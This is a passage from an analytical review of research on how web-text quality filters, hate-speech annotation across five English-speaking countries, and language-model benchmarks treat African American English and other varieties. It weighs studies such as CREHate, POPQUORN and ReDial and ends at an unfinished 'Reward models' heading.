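This test has a serious weakness. It used only documents that the classifier labeled with at least 80% confidence, but the native speakers had found African American English in less than a third of such texts in C4. If the documents in this test were similar, many of the low scores went to lists of rappers and search terms, which a filter should remove. The African American documents were also about a third shorter, and at least some quality filters give shorter texts lower scores.

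A second test used more reliable sources: interviews with African American speakers, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Most filters gave the interviews the highest scores, so they did not treat all African American English alike. But this test had no interviews or tweets in White Mainstream English for comparison. Researchers would need the same content written in both varieties to isolate the effect of the variety.

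### The C4 word list

An older, simpler filter, used to build C4, had a more obvious effect. It removed every page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual terms, whatever the context. A 2021 audit by Dodge and colleagues found that the list disproportionately removed African American English. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit also found that such lists suppress harmless pages by gay and transgender people and sex educators.

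Deas and colleagues counted 395 million documents in C4 without the list, of which their classifier labelled 447,032 as African American English. With the list, C4 has 365 million documents, of which 280,604 are labelled as African American English. The list therefore removed 37% of the documents labelled as African American English and about 8% of all documents.

Part of that difference comes from song lyrics, which often contain swear words. The native speakers also found inappropriate and stereotyped texts more often among those the list had removed, so it partly worked as intended. But it also changed the mix of grammatical features in the remaining texts. Sentences without a form of "be", as in "he running", were the most common feature before the list was applied and much less common afterwards. Annotators' judgements of offensive language raise similar questions about African American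 English, but the word list didn't involve annotators.

Stranisci and colleagues tested the same list on sentences from newer web text that at least one of four filters had flagged. The list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned other people's gender without identifying them as transgender. This bias depends on whom a page mentions, so it can remove pages written in any variety of English.

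### Whether better benchmark scores justify filtering

Developers filter web pages because it tends to raise models' benchmark scores. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on the pages that filters rated highest, using several reference sets and levels of strictness. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as they kept fewer pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of quality filter, and a simple word-based classifier worked best.

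In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) found that heavy filtering made models do worse on tests. Gao trained the models on text filtered with GPT-3's rule, at values of α from 1 to 8. The amount of text was always 40 gigabytes, so any difference between the models came from which pages the filter kept.

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) used rules about matters such as punctuation instead of a trained quality filter, and these also improved a model's benchmark results. The rules didn't change the proportions of more and less Wikipedia-like pages. Developers can evidently remove a lot of junk and improve a model without removing pages for being unlike Wikipedia.

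Trained filters seem to improve language models mainly by removing the worst web text, rather than by making the corpus more like the filter's reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues compared models trained on increasingly strict selections. With most reference sets, the models got better at predicting the reference text at first and then got worse, even while their benchmark scores rose. If the gains came from making the corpus more like the reference set, the models should have become steadily better at predicting the reference text.

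This defence is limited because the benchmarks contain mostly standard American English, so a filter could remove every page in Nigerian English without lowering the scores. Such a filter might still help Nigerian users if the model improves enough overall to more than make up for the missing pages. To find out, researchers would have to train matching models with and without a filter and test both on several varieties of English, which none of these studies did.

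### Filters in current corpora

Newer filters rely less on Wikipedia as a direct model. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline, the corpus from *DataComp-LM*, was trained on positive examples from Reddit explanations and a collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots. For FineWeb-Edu, a large language model rated web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and developers trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings. Similar filters also helped select training text for Llama 3 and SmolLM3.

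The preference for Wikipedia's style seems to have persisted after the change. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while keeping their information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two Nvidia filters rose slightly more. Depending on the filter, between 5% and 7% of the pages failed originally but passed after rewriting. Scores from FineWeb-Edu's filter rose in all 26 subject areas that the researchers tested with it.

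Some of that increase may be deserved, since a rewritten page is probably better organised and less cluttered, which would help a reader learn from it. But the large model also rated pages more generously than students did. When students rated 100 pages by the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers had picked those whose scores changed most after rewriting.

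Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not study varieties of English, but researchers could use their method to do so. They could take pages by Nigerian or Indian writers, change only the local vocabulary and grammar to standard American English, and compare the filters' scores for the two versions. The filters are public and small, so this would take far less computing power than training a new language model.

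## Hate-speech labels from five English-speaking countries

Most hate-speech detectors, unlike the word list used to filter C4, learn from posts that people have labelled, so they can reproduce those people's views of what is hateful. In American datasets this has led to racial bias, because outsiders often judge African American English too harshly. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) tested whether annotators in five English-speaking countries would label the same posts differently. The labels did differ, but most of the disagreement would probably have arisen even if nationality made no difference, and the rest has several possible causes.

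### How CREHate was built

The dataset, CREHate, has 1,580 posts. SBIC, an earlier dataset drawn mostly from sites with many American users and labelled by workers in the United States and Canada, supplied 980 of them. For the other 600, Lee and colleagues asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa which groups are targets of hatred in their country and what hateful words people use for them. They then searched Reddit and the YouTube channels of local news organisations, and kept 150 comments per country.

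Two people from each country labelled 300 candidate comments. The researchers kept 50 that neither person called hateful, 50 that one did and 50 that both did, so the two had disagreed about a third of the local posts.

Five annotators in each of the four countries and the United States then labelled every post "hate" or "non-hate", and the majority decided that country's label. All annotators were nationals and residents of their country and had spent most of their lives there. The guidelines defined hate speech as an attack on a group or person because of an inherent characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Annotators were also asked to consider how others of their nationality would see the post, so the labels may partly reflect what they assumed their compatriots thought.

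### How often the countries agreed

All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. The remaining 18.3% split three to two. Five countries make ten pairs, of which six agree in a four-to-one split and four agree in a three-to-two split. Average agreement between two countries was therefore

0.562 × 1 + 0.255 × 0.6 + 0.183 × 0.4 = 0.788,

or 78.8%. Agreement was highest between Australia and Britain, at 83.7%, and lowest between Singapore and South Africa, at 74.0%.

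These figures depend heavily on which posts the researchers chose. Average agreement was 80.5% on the SBIC posts and 76.2% on the local ones. Local references may explain the difference, but so may the decision to include many comments on which two locals had already disagreed. Ordinary posts would produce far more agreement because so few are hateful. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* that 0.29% of the tweets posted on one day in 2022 were hateful.

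### Comparison with random groups

Two groups of annotators can disagree even if their countries have identical views. Suppose that 60% of people in both countries would call a certain post hateful. A majority of five randomly chosen people will call it hateful 68% of the time, so two such groups will reach different verdicts 43% of the time. Disagreement between countries is evidence of a national difference only if it exceeds the disagreement expected from random selection.

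To estimate that variation, Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 labels for each post, drew two random groups of five, and took the majority label in each. They calculated how often the two majority labels matched across the whole dataset, and repeated the process 100,000 times.

| Groups compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Australia and Britain | 83.7% |
| Random groups, average | 81% |
| Country pairs, average | 78.8% |
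| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% |

The random groups disagreed on about 19% of posts and the countries on about 21%, so grouping annotators by country increased disagreement by only about two percentage points on average. The increase was seven points for Singapore and South Africa. The random results had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so a gap of seven is very unlikely to be due to chance.

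However, this test shuffles labels rather than people. An unusually strict annotator affects every post they label, but the shuffling spreads those labels across the random groups. Singapore's 103 annotators supplied 7,900 labels, about 77 each, while Britain's 405 supplied about 20 each. A few strict or careless Singaporeans could therefore have shifted their country's results noticeably. Having a second panel of Singaporeans label the same posts would show how much the results depend on who was chosen.

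### What local knowledge changes

One South African comment calls the EFF a terrorist organisation rather than a political party. The initials stand for the Economic Freedom Fighters, a South African party, but to many Americans they mean the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. An annotator who has never heard of the party can't tell whom the comment attacks, or whether it is ordinary political abuse or a veiled attack on the party's supporters.

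Another comment reads "Rainbow turned completely black". South Africa is often called the "rainbow nation", so the comment is probably a complaint about race. Of the five groups of annotators, only South Africa's labelled it as hate. If each country had one vote, the label would be "non-hate", even though the South Africans were the most likely to understand the remark.

Annotators could also answer "I don't know", which is more direct evidence of missing knowledge. The table shows the average percentage of these answers for the local posts.

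| Origin of posts | Australian annotators | British | Singaporean | South African | American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4.8 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Britain | 5.8 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Singapore | 8.8 | 10.4 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| South Africa | 14.0 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

Australian and British annotators were about three times as likely as South Africans to be unsure about South African posts. The final labels don't show this uncertainty because the researchers collected five definite answers for every post. The Americans were rarely unsure about any posts, including those about South African politics. Lee and colleagues suggest that these experienced Mechanical Turk workers avoided the "I don't know" option. If so, their low rate of uncertainty reflects how they were recruited rather than what Americans know.

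Annotators from different countries sometimes disagree even about comments that take no local knowledge to understand. One British comment asks how many immigrants will go back home. Most Australian and British annotators labelled it hateful, but most annotators from the other three countries did not.

Two of the researchers sorted 400 of the 692 disputed posts by the likely reason for the disagreement. They attributed 44.3% to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjective matters such as political opinions and tolerance of swearing. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason. But they did not ask the annotators to explain their answers, and they assigned "personal bias" to posts about divisive topics without knowing the annotators' opinions.

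### Whether nationality caused the differences

Lee and colleagues hired their American annotators through Mechanical Turk, their Singaporeans through Tictag and everyone else through Prolific. Platforms attract different people and encourage different habits, as the American "I don't know" answers suggest, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have biased the results. The platforms can't explain all the differences between countries, because Britain and the United States had the second-highest agreement despite using different ones. But Tictag supplied all the Singaporeans and nobody else, so the study can't separate the effect of living in Singapore from the effect of working for Tictag.

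The annotators' ages also differed by country. People in their twenties made up 73% of the South Africans, 60% of the Singaporeans and only 3% of the Americans. These gaps may matter less than they appear to, because Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between age groups when they compared labels across the whole pool. They did find differences by race, but race overlaps with country. All the Singaporeans were recorded as Asian, and 89% of the British annotators were white.

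Noise is another possible explanation. Agreement among annotators from the same country was lowest in Singapore (0.344) and South Africa (0.351), compared with 0.462 in the United States, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Less consistent groups produce less predictable majority labels, which lowers their agreement with every other group, including each other. The low consistency could be cultural, since people in a diverse country may have more varied views, or some annotators may have been less careful.

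#### The correlation with cultural distance

To support a cultural explanation, Lee and colleagues compared label agreement with an index of cultural distance based on surveys of work-related values. Labels from countries further apart on the index agreed less (correlation −0.658, *p* = 0.039). However, the ten country pairs used in the correlation are far from independent, because each of the five countries appears in four of them.

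The index also separates the four pairs that include Singapore, with distances between 2.178 and 3.842, from the other six, which are all below 0.5. The correlation therefore mostly shows that Singapore is unusual on both measures. If one country stood out on each measure for unrelated reasons, there would be a one in five chance of it being the same country, so the correlation is much weaker evidence than the *p*-value suggests.

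Within the clusters, the index poorly predicts which pairs of countries agreed most and least. On the index, Singapore is closer to South Africa than to any of the other three countries, but that pair agreed least of all. Australia and the United States are the closest pair, at 0.015, but were not among the two pairs that agreed most.

### Irony judged by annotators from one platform

For *EPIC*, Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) avoided the platform problem by recruiting all their annotators through Prolific. They asked 74 annotators from Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States whether the replies in 3,000 short online exchanges were ironic. The exchanges came equally from the five countries. No annotators living in India were available, so the Indian group consisted of Indian nationals living elsewhere.

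At least one annotator dissented on 67% of the exchanges. Indian annotators agreed with the overall majority labels less than Irish annotators did, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.413 compared with 0.500. With about 15 people in each group, the *p*-value for this difference was 0.062, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. With ten pairs of countries to compare, a gap of this size in one of them could easily be chance.

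Frenda and colleagues also trained a separate BERT model on each group's labels and compared the models' predictions for the same exchanges. Models for different nationalities agreed 88% to 97% of the time, compared with 85% for men and women and 71% to 87% for different generations, so nationality made the least difference. The British and Irish models differed most and the Indian and Australian ones least, which doesn't fit easily with a simple idea of cultural distance. But the models were not very accurate, and most of the exchanges were not ironic, so some models may have agreed mainly because they labelled most exchanges "not ironic".

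### Strict individuals and apparent group differences

Ratings can also differ between groups within one country. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 judgements by 1,484 people chosen to match the American population in sex, age and race. In one part of it, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black annotators' ratings were about 0.29 points higher than white annotators'. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did.

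Pei and Jurgens also compared their annotators' ratings with the comments' original scores. White annotators' average ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with those scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens infer that the original annotators were probably white. But the sample matched the population, so each comment had several ratings from white annotators and perhaps only one from a Black annotator. An average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so it would usually correlate better with any other score.

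Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found a more serious problem with the group differences. A rating can be thought of as a sum,

rating = average + group effect + comment effect + annotator effect + noise.

Pei and Jurgens's calculation included the comment effect but left out the annotator effect, which is a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Each person rated about 50 comments, so one strict Black annotator counted almost as 50 separate pieces of evidence that Black people are strict raters.

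When Maurer and colleagues added the annotator effect, none of the group differences remained statistically significant. The estimated difference between Black and Asian annotators hardly changed, from 0.183 to 0.187, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160. This gives a 95% range of roughly −0.13 to 0.50, so the data are consistent with no difference, but also with a larger one than Pei and Jurgens reported. CREHate's comparison with random groups has a similar weakness, because it also doesn't account for the habits of individual annotators.

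Uneven assignment of comments to annotators can also create a false effect. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu annotators seemed to respond differently to comments containing slang, misspellings or non-Latin characters. This apparent effect of religion came from how the comments and annotators had been sampled. Comments with many such words happened to have more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. Uneven assignment can't explain the differences between countries in CREHate, because annotators from all five countries labelled every post.

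A further test used D3CODE, a set of comments that people in several countries had rated for toxicity. Maurer and colleagues split its annotators into two similar halves and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. Country had no reliable effect by itself, but some combinations of country and other traits did, such as being Egyptian and having a certain social status. Their method discards small or uncertain effects, so it may have missed a modest influence of country. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns that a group's average does not reliably predict how one member will label a post.

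### How language models scored against each country's labels

Lee and colleagues tested five language models on CREHate, including November 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The models labelled the posts without any training on the dataset. In *CALM*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) later trained a system based on Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, to take account of culture. The table shows how often four of these systems' answers matched each country's labels.

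| System | United States | Britain | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.6% | 79.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.6% | 72.5% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| Flan-T5 | 67.5% | 68.6% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| CALM | 85.3% | 85.0% | 83.2% | 83.4% | 81.4% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the GPT models agree most with labels from the United States, Britain and Australia, but the scores only partly support this. GPT-4 matched American and British labels best, but it did no better on Australian labels than on South African ones, and GPT-3.5 matched Singaporean labels better than American ones. Flan-T5 scored almost the same on all five countries' labels.

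Lee and colleagues also looked only at posts on which all five annotators in a country agreed. GPT-4 matched 95.3% of those labels for the United States and 87.1% for Singapore. This makes noisy labels a less likely explanation for GPT-4's low score for Singapore, although annotators in the two countries were unanimous about different posts. This result does not rule out an effect of Tictag. GPT-4's score against Singapore's labels fell slightly, from 74.7% to 73.3%, when it was told to answer for Singapore.

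Shen and colleagues' system had a smaller gap between the United States and Singapore, of 3.9 points instead of 6.0, but it had the advantage of being trained for the task. Their GPT-4 comparison reuses the 2023 scores, so neither study shows how current models from OpenAI or Anthropic would do. A model could also match every country's labels equally well and still be a poor moderator. When Tonneau and colleagues tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, on representative tweets, it could find most of the hateful ones only by wrongly flagging many others.

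### Separate labels for each country

CREHate keeps five labels for each post, one per country, so a developer in South Africa can use the South African judgement of the "rainbow" comment. A single majority vote would have removed that judgement from the data. Separate labels also let developers check whether a detector works less well for one country than another, even if nobody knows why the countries disagree.

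Lee and colleagues also trained models on these labels. One method put a country code at the start of each post so that a single model could learn a different answer for each country. With Twitter-RoBERTa, this raised the F1 score from 67.5 to 73.5 for Singapore's labels and from 68.5 to 70.7 for South Africa's, compared with training on one country's labels alone. But the combined model learned from five times as many labels, which might have helped regardless of the annotators' countries. The test set had only about 237 posts, and another model, BERTweet, got slightly worse at predicting South Africa's labels. The researchers did not compare these models with one trained on the majority label from all 25 annotators for each post, which would be the most useful test.

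Keeping more labels doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset in which 42.6% of the disagreement was about whether a post was hateful or offensive. Accuracy was more than 22 points lower on disputed posts than on posts that annotators agreed on. The gap was 28 points for a model that learned each annotator's labels separately.

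#### The cost

CREHate has 39,500 labels, five per post from each of five countries. Using annotators from only one country would have required 7,900. Lee and colleagues advertised £0.90 for labelling 15 posts, or 6p a label. At that rate, labels from all five countries would cost about £2,400 and labels from one country about £470, before platform fees and rejected answers. This is affordable for a small test set. The same design would need 13.5 million labels for a dataset as large as Tonneau and colleagues' 540,000 tweets, and would cost about £810,000. It would also expose many more people to hateful posts.

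Dividing an existing set of labels is cheaper but leaves few labels for each group. Frenda and colleagues collected fewer than five judgements per exchange, an average of less than one from each of their five countries, so a country's "majority" label is often one person's opinion.

Maurer and colleagues worry that research groups with little money could not afford many labels for every post. They suggest spending more on posts likely to divide people, for example by having many women judge posts that contain slurs aimed at women. For a dataset like CREHate, a team could start with two annotators per country and add more only when those two disagree or answer "I don't know". This would save money on obvious cases, but it could miss posts that outsiders confidently misunderstand.

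National labels can also hide the views of minorities within a country. One CREHate post complains about the attitude of Malays in Singapore, where most people are ethnically Chinese. A Singaporean majority vote could overrule the Malay annotators, just as a worldwide vote could overrule the Singaporeans. Readers can't tell from CREHate's demographic table whether this happened, because it groups Malay and Chinese Singaporeans together as "Asian". Publishing each annotator's labels with some background information lets later researchers group the annotators differently. Frenda and colleagues did this for irony, as did Casola, Frenda and colleagues (2024) in MultiPICo, an irony dataset in several languages.

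## African American English judged by outsiders

Annotators from outside a community can outvote its members on how to label its speech, even when everyone lives in the same country. Millions of Americans speak African American English, a variety with its own grammar and close ties to Black communities, but most annotators of American datasets probably do not. Hate-speech detectors trained on these annotators' labels have mistaken harmless tweets in African American English for offensive ones. Newer language models also make more mistakes when a question is in African American English, though it is much less clear that annotators are the cause.

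### Grammar that outsiders can misread

"She be running" means that she runs often, according to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. A reader who thinks "be" is an error for "is" will think she is running now. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, searched tweets for this form and two others. The last column shows how much more common each form was among users whose vocabulary they linked to Black neighbourhoods than among users whose vocabulary they linked to white ones.

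| Form | Example | Meaning | Times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| "be" for a habit | "I be tripping bruh" | I keep overreacting | 12 |
| "gon" for the future | "Then she gon be single Af" | She is going to be very single | 14 |
| "done" for a completed action | "I done laughed so hard that I'm weak" | I have laughed so hard that I'm weak | 9 |

Some spellings also follow pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about". Not all African Americans speak the variety, and some of its speakers are not African American.

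### Finding the variety in tweets

Twitter accounts rarely state the owner's race or dialect, so Blodgett and colleagues used location instead:

1. They took 59.2 million conversational tweets that 2.8 million users in the United States had sent in 2013 with their location attached.
2. They looked up the census figures for the small area each tweet came from, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged them for each user.
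3. They trained a model to link words with four census groups: Black, white, Hispanic and Asian.
4. They collected the tweets of users whose words the model linked to the Black group with a probability of at least 80%.

In step 3, the model repeatedly guesses which group's vocabulary each word belongs to. The guess depends on how common the word is in that vocabulary and on the group's expected share of the tweet,

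(*n* + 10π) / (*N* + 10),

where *N* is the number of other words in the tweet, *n* is how many of them the model currently assigns to the group, and π is the group's share of the population where the author tweets. Suppose a tweet has ten other words, the model assigns two of them to the Black group, and 60% of the people in the author's area are Black. The expected share is (2 + 6)/20, or 40%. The area counts as much as ten words do, and the average tweet had fewer than ten.

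This produced 830,000 tweets linked to Black neighbourhoods and 7.3 million linked to white ones. To check the method, Blodgett and colleagues looked up 31 spellings that earlier researchers had connected with African American pronunciation. The model linked 30 of them to the Black group, all except "brotha", which other Americans have adopted.

Standard language tools did worse on the first set of tweets. A popular language detector, langid.py, classified 13.2% of them as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the second set. Blodgett and colleagues read 300 tweets that langid.py or Twitter's detector had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language. A grammar-analysis program found 64.0% of the grammatical relations they checked in the first set and 80.4% in the second.

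### Offensive labels and the classifiers that learned them

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, applied this dialect detector to two widely used collections of labelled tweets. The first has about 25,000 tweets labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "none", and the second has about 100,000 labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none". The probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35). Its correlation with "hate speech" in the first collection was slightly negative, so those annotators tended to label the tweets offensive rather than hateful.

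Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The table shows how often each classifier labelled test tweets "offensive" or "abusive" when the annotators had labelled them as something else.

| Collection and wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These are mistakes even by the annotators' own standards. The classifiers also made the opposite mistake more often with white-aligned tweets. The second classifier wrongly gave the label "none" to 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had objected to or marked as spam, compared with 4.2% of the African American English ones. Both kinds of mistake widened the gap already in the labels.

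Overall accuracy would not have shown this. The first classifier labelled 94.3% of the African American English test tweets correctly, but only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Yet it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the African American English tweets that annotators had not labelled "offensive". Its accuracy could be that high only if such tweets were rare. If *q* is their share of the African American English test tweets, these false alarms make up 0.463*q* of the total. All errors make up 5.7%, so *q* is at most 0.057/0.463, or about 12%. Annotators had therefore labelled at least about 88% of these test tweets "offensive". A classifier trained on such data will learn to associate the dialect's vocabulary with offensiveness.

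The classifiers showed the same pattern on other tweets. In tweets collected by Blodgett and colleagues, the first classifier gave those in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. Sap and colleagues also used tweets by survey participants who had stated their own race, which avoids relying on the dialect detector. The averages were 20.0% for Black participants and 13.5% for white participants. These comparisons rely on the assumption that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, which Sap and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reported similar bias in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets.

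#### How the tweets were chosen

The annotators may not be solely to blame for that 88%. The first collection's creators had searched Twitter with 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. Researchers often do this because hateful tweets are rare. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) point out that such a search misses hateful posts without the listed words and picks up harmless posts that contain them, such as one that begins "Don't call me black no more".

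Some of the listed words are insults when outsiders use them but friendly among Black speakers. A search for them would collect many friendly tweets in African American English, which annotators could misread. White-aligned tweets might match the list through a more innocent word, such as "trash", and get the label "none". The correlation of 0.42 would then come from both the choice of tweets and the annotators' judgement, with no way to tell from it how much each contributed. The tweets in the second collection were chosen differently, and more than half are labelled "none". Its correlation was almost as high, so searching for hate words is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

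### Telling annotators about the author

Sap and colleagues separated the two explanations with an experiment. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether each of 1,351 tweets from both collections was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw its likely dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The researchers asked a third group to consider the author's likely race. Each group gave five judgements per tweet. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

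| Information given | Could offend anyone | Offends the worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All three groups judged the same tweets, so the differences can't come from the source text. Knowing more about the author changed the workers' judgements, and the fall from 42.5% to 30.1% is large for a few lines of extra instructions. For the second question, only information about race made a statistically significant difference.

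This is the best evidence in these studies that annotators contribute to the bias, but three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered "no" to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues also had no judgements by speakers of African American English for comparison, so the lower figures are not necessarily closer to how those speakers would read the tweets.

The experiment also does not show that Black annotators would have been more lenient. Black and white annotators did not reliably differ in their POPQUORN ratings of Reddit comments, and being Black is not the same as knowing the dialect. A direct test would have speakers and non-speakers of African American English label the same tweets without any hints.

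### What the dialect detector recognises

The correlations with toxicity labels also depend on software that estimates a tweet's dialect, and later work has shown that these estimates are rough. The software processes words one at a time, so it does much better with distinctive spellings such as "iont" and can't recognise "She be running" as African American English, because each word in it is ordinary.

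*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested the detector on 2,365 tweets and other texts in African American English and on versions rewritten by people in standard English. On average, the detector gave the originals a 39% probability of being African American English and a 34% probability of being white-aligned, compared with 19% and 48% for the standard versions. It ranks the two sets correctly but is unreliable for a single text. Mire and colleagues also used programs to convert chatbot answers into African American English, and the detector still rated these as far more likely to be white-aligned.

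The detector's output matches race even less closely. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between that output and Twitter users' self-reported race, so each explains about 4% of the variation in the other. Native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study found that such classifiers can also misjudge web pages.

Swear words also make it hard to tell whether annotators are judging the dialect. Perspective, a toxicity detector owned by Google's parent company, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. Speakers of African American English can use the first sentence as a neutral way of saying the second. But annotators who object to "ass" in anyone's tweet would produce a correlation between the dialect and toxicity ratings even if they had no view of the dialect. Comparing ratings of tweets that contain the same swear words in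 different varieties of English would help show whether annotators are reacting to the words or the dialect.

Most of this criticism does not undermine the experiment with the three groups of workers. The detector must have mislabelled some tweets, but every group judged the same tweets.

### Reasoning problems rewritten by speakers

Reasoning questions have correct answers in any variety of English, whereas people can disagree about whether a tweet is offensive. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReDial, a benchmark of 1,216 pairs of questions about programming, logic, maths and planning, taken from seven existing benchmarks. Thirteen speakers of African American English rewrote the questions in that variety and checked each other's work for naturalness. Other people then checked that no essential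 information had changed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models tested.

| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 |

Every model did worse on the rewritten questions, and the difference was statistically significant for all but Llama 3 8B. The average fell from 59.7% to 52.9%.

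GPT-4o's large drop came mostly from one kind of task. On the 240 planning questions, which ask how long a set of overlapping steps will take, its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, accounting for about 113 of the 141 correct answers it lost. When it was prompted to reason step by step, its planning score fell only from 76.2% to 66.2%. So GPT-4o could often work out the answer from the African American English version, but it was less likely to do so without that prompt.

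#### Dialect or any rewriting

As with the rewritten BoolQ questions, any change of wording might have caused some of this drop. Lin and colleagues added typos to the standard questions until the text was as hard for models to predict as the African American English, but the larger models still did worse on the dialect. They also applied grammatical rules to the standard questions, which reduced accuracy less than the speakers' rewriting did.

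Neither comparison uses a new standard English version written by a person, so familiarity with the original wording could still explain part of the drop. A person rewriting a problem can also make it less clear. Lin and colleagues list "4 fewer boxes of apple pie than on Sunday" among the phrases that may have confused models, but that phrase could appear in any variety of English. Other errors seem to come from the dialect. In one programming question, GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function" as a general statement and missed the name the function was supposed to have.

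ReDial scores models against fixed answers, so no annotator's opinion of the dialect affects the score. The results don't explain why models do worse on the dialect, because models learn from both web text and human judgements, and Lin and colleagues tested only finished models.

### Tokens, training text and GPT-5.5

Newer models than those in that study still show the gap. In August 2026, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested several on a corrected version of ReDial. When reasoning step by step, GPT-5.5 answered 91.1% of the standard questions correctly and 88.0% of the African American English ones, which means it made about a third more errors on the latter. The 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen fell from 92.3% to 87.9%.

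Random rewording seems less likely to explain these results. In a further test of nine smaller models, accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 points on the African American English questions, but by at most 1.2 points with typos, odd capital letters or machine translation into other languages.

#### The tokenizer's part

Yang then looked for the cause at each stage of building a model, starting with the tokenizer. The tokenizer used about 0.07 more tokens per word for tweets in African American English than for versions rewritten in standard English.

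To test whether this matters, Yang forced nine models to read the questions one character at a time, which removes any difference in how whole words are split. If the tokenizer caused the accuracy gap, the gap should have shrunk, but it grew in five models and shrank in four. The usual tokenizer is therefore unlikely to do much harm when a model answers a question. It could still have affected what the models learned, because all nine were trained with it.

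Another result suggests that token counts are a poor guide. Yang counted the tokens in stories and conversations that a program had rewritten in five varieties of English. The African American, Appalachian and Chicano versions were longer than the standard originals, but the Indian and Singaporean ones were shorter, perhaps because the program's rules for those varieties remove more small words. Yet Pan and colleagues' models did slightly worse on BoolQ when the same program had rewritten it in Indian English.

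Yang notes that the ranking loosely follows the average US incomes of the groups that speak each variety. With only six varieties, including the standard one, this could easily be a coincidence.

#### What the models learned

Yang also measured gradients, the changes that training on a text would make to a model's internal numbers. On a scale where 1 means identical in direction, the gradients for the standard and African American English versions of the same problem were less similar (0.35) than those for two unrelated problems in standard English (0.57).

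Yang concludes that the dialect is harder for models to learn from. A more cautious reading is that these gradients reflect a text's style more than its content. Two unrelated problems in standard English share much formal phrasing that the rewritten versions lack. Deleting 15% of a text's characters had almost the same effect (0.36) as changing its dialect.

All nine models also predicted the African American English versions less well, as expected if they were trained on little of the variety, which is scarce in the open pretraining corpora. But Yang trained no models, so the study can't show that adding more African American English would close the gap.

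### Reward models

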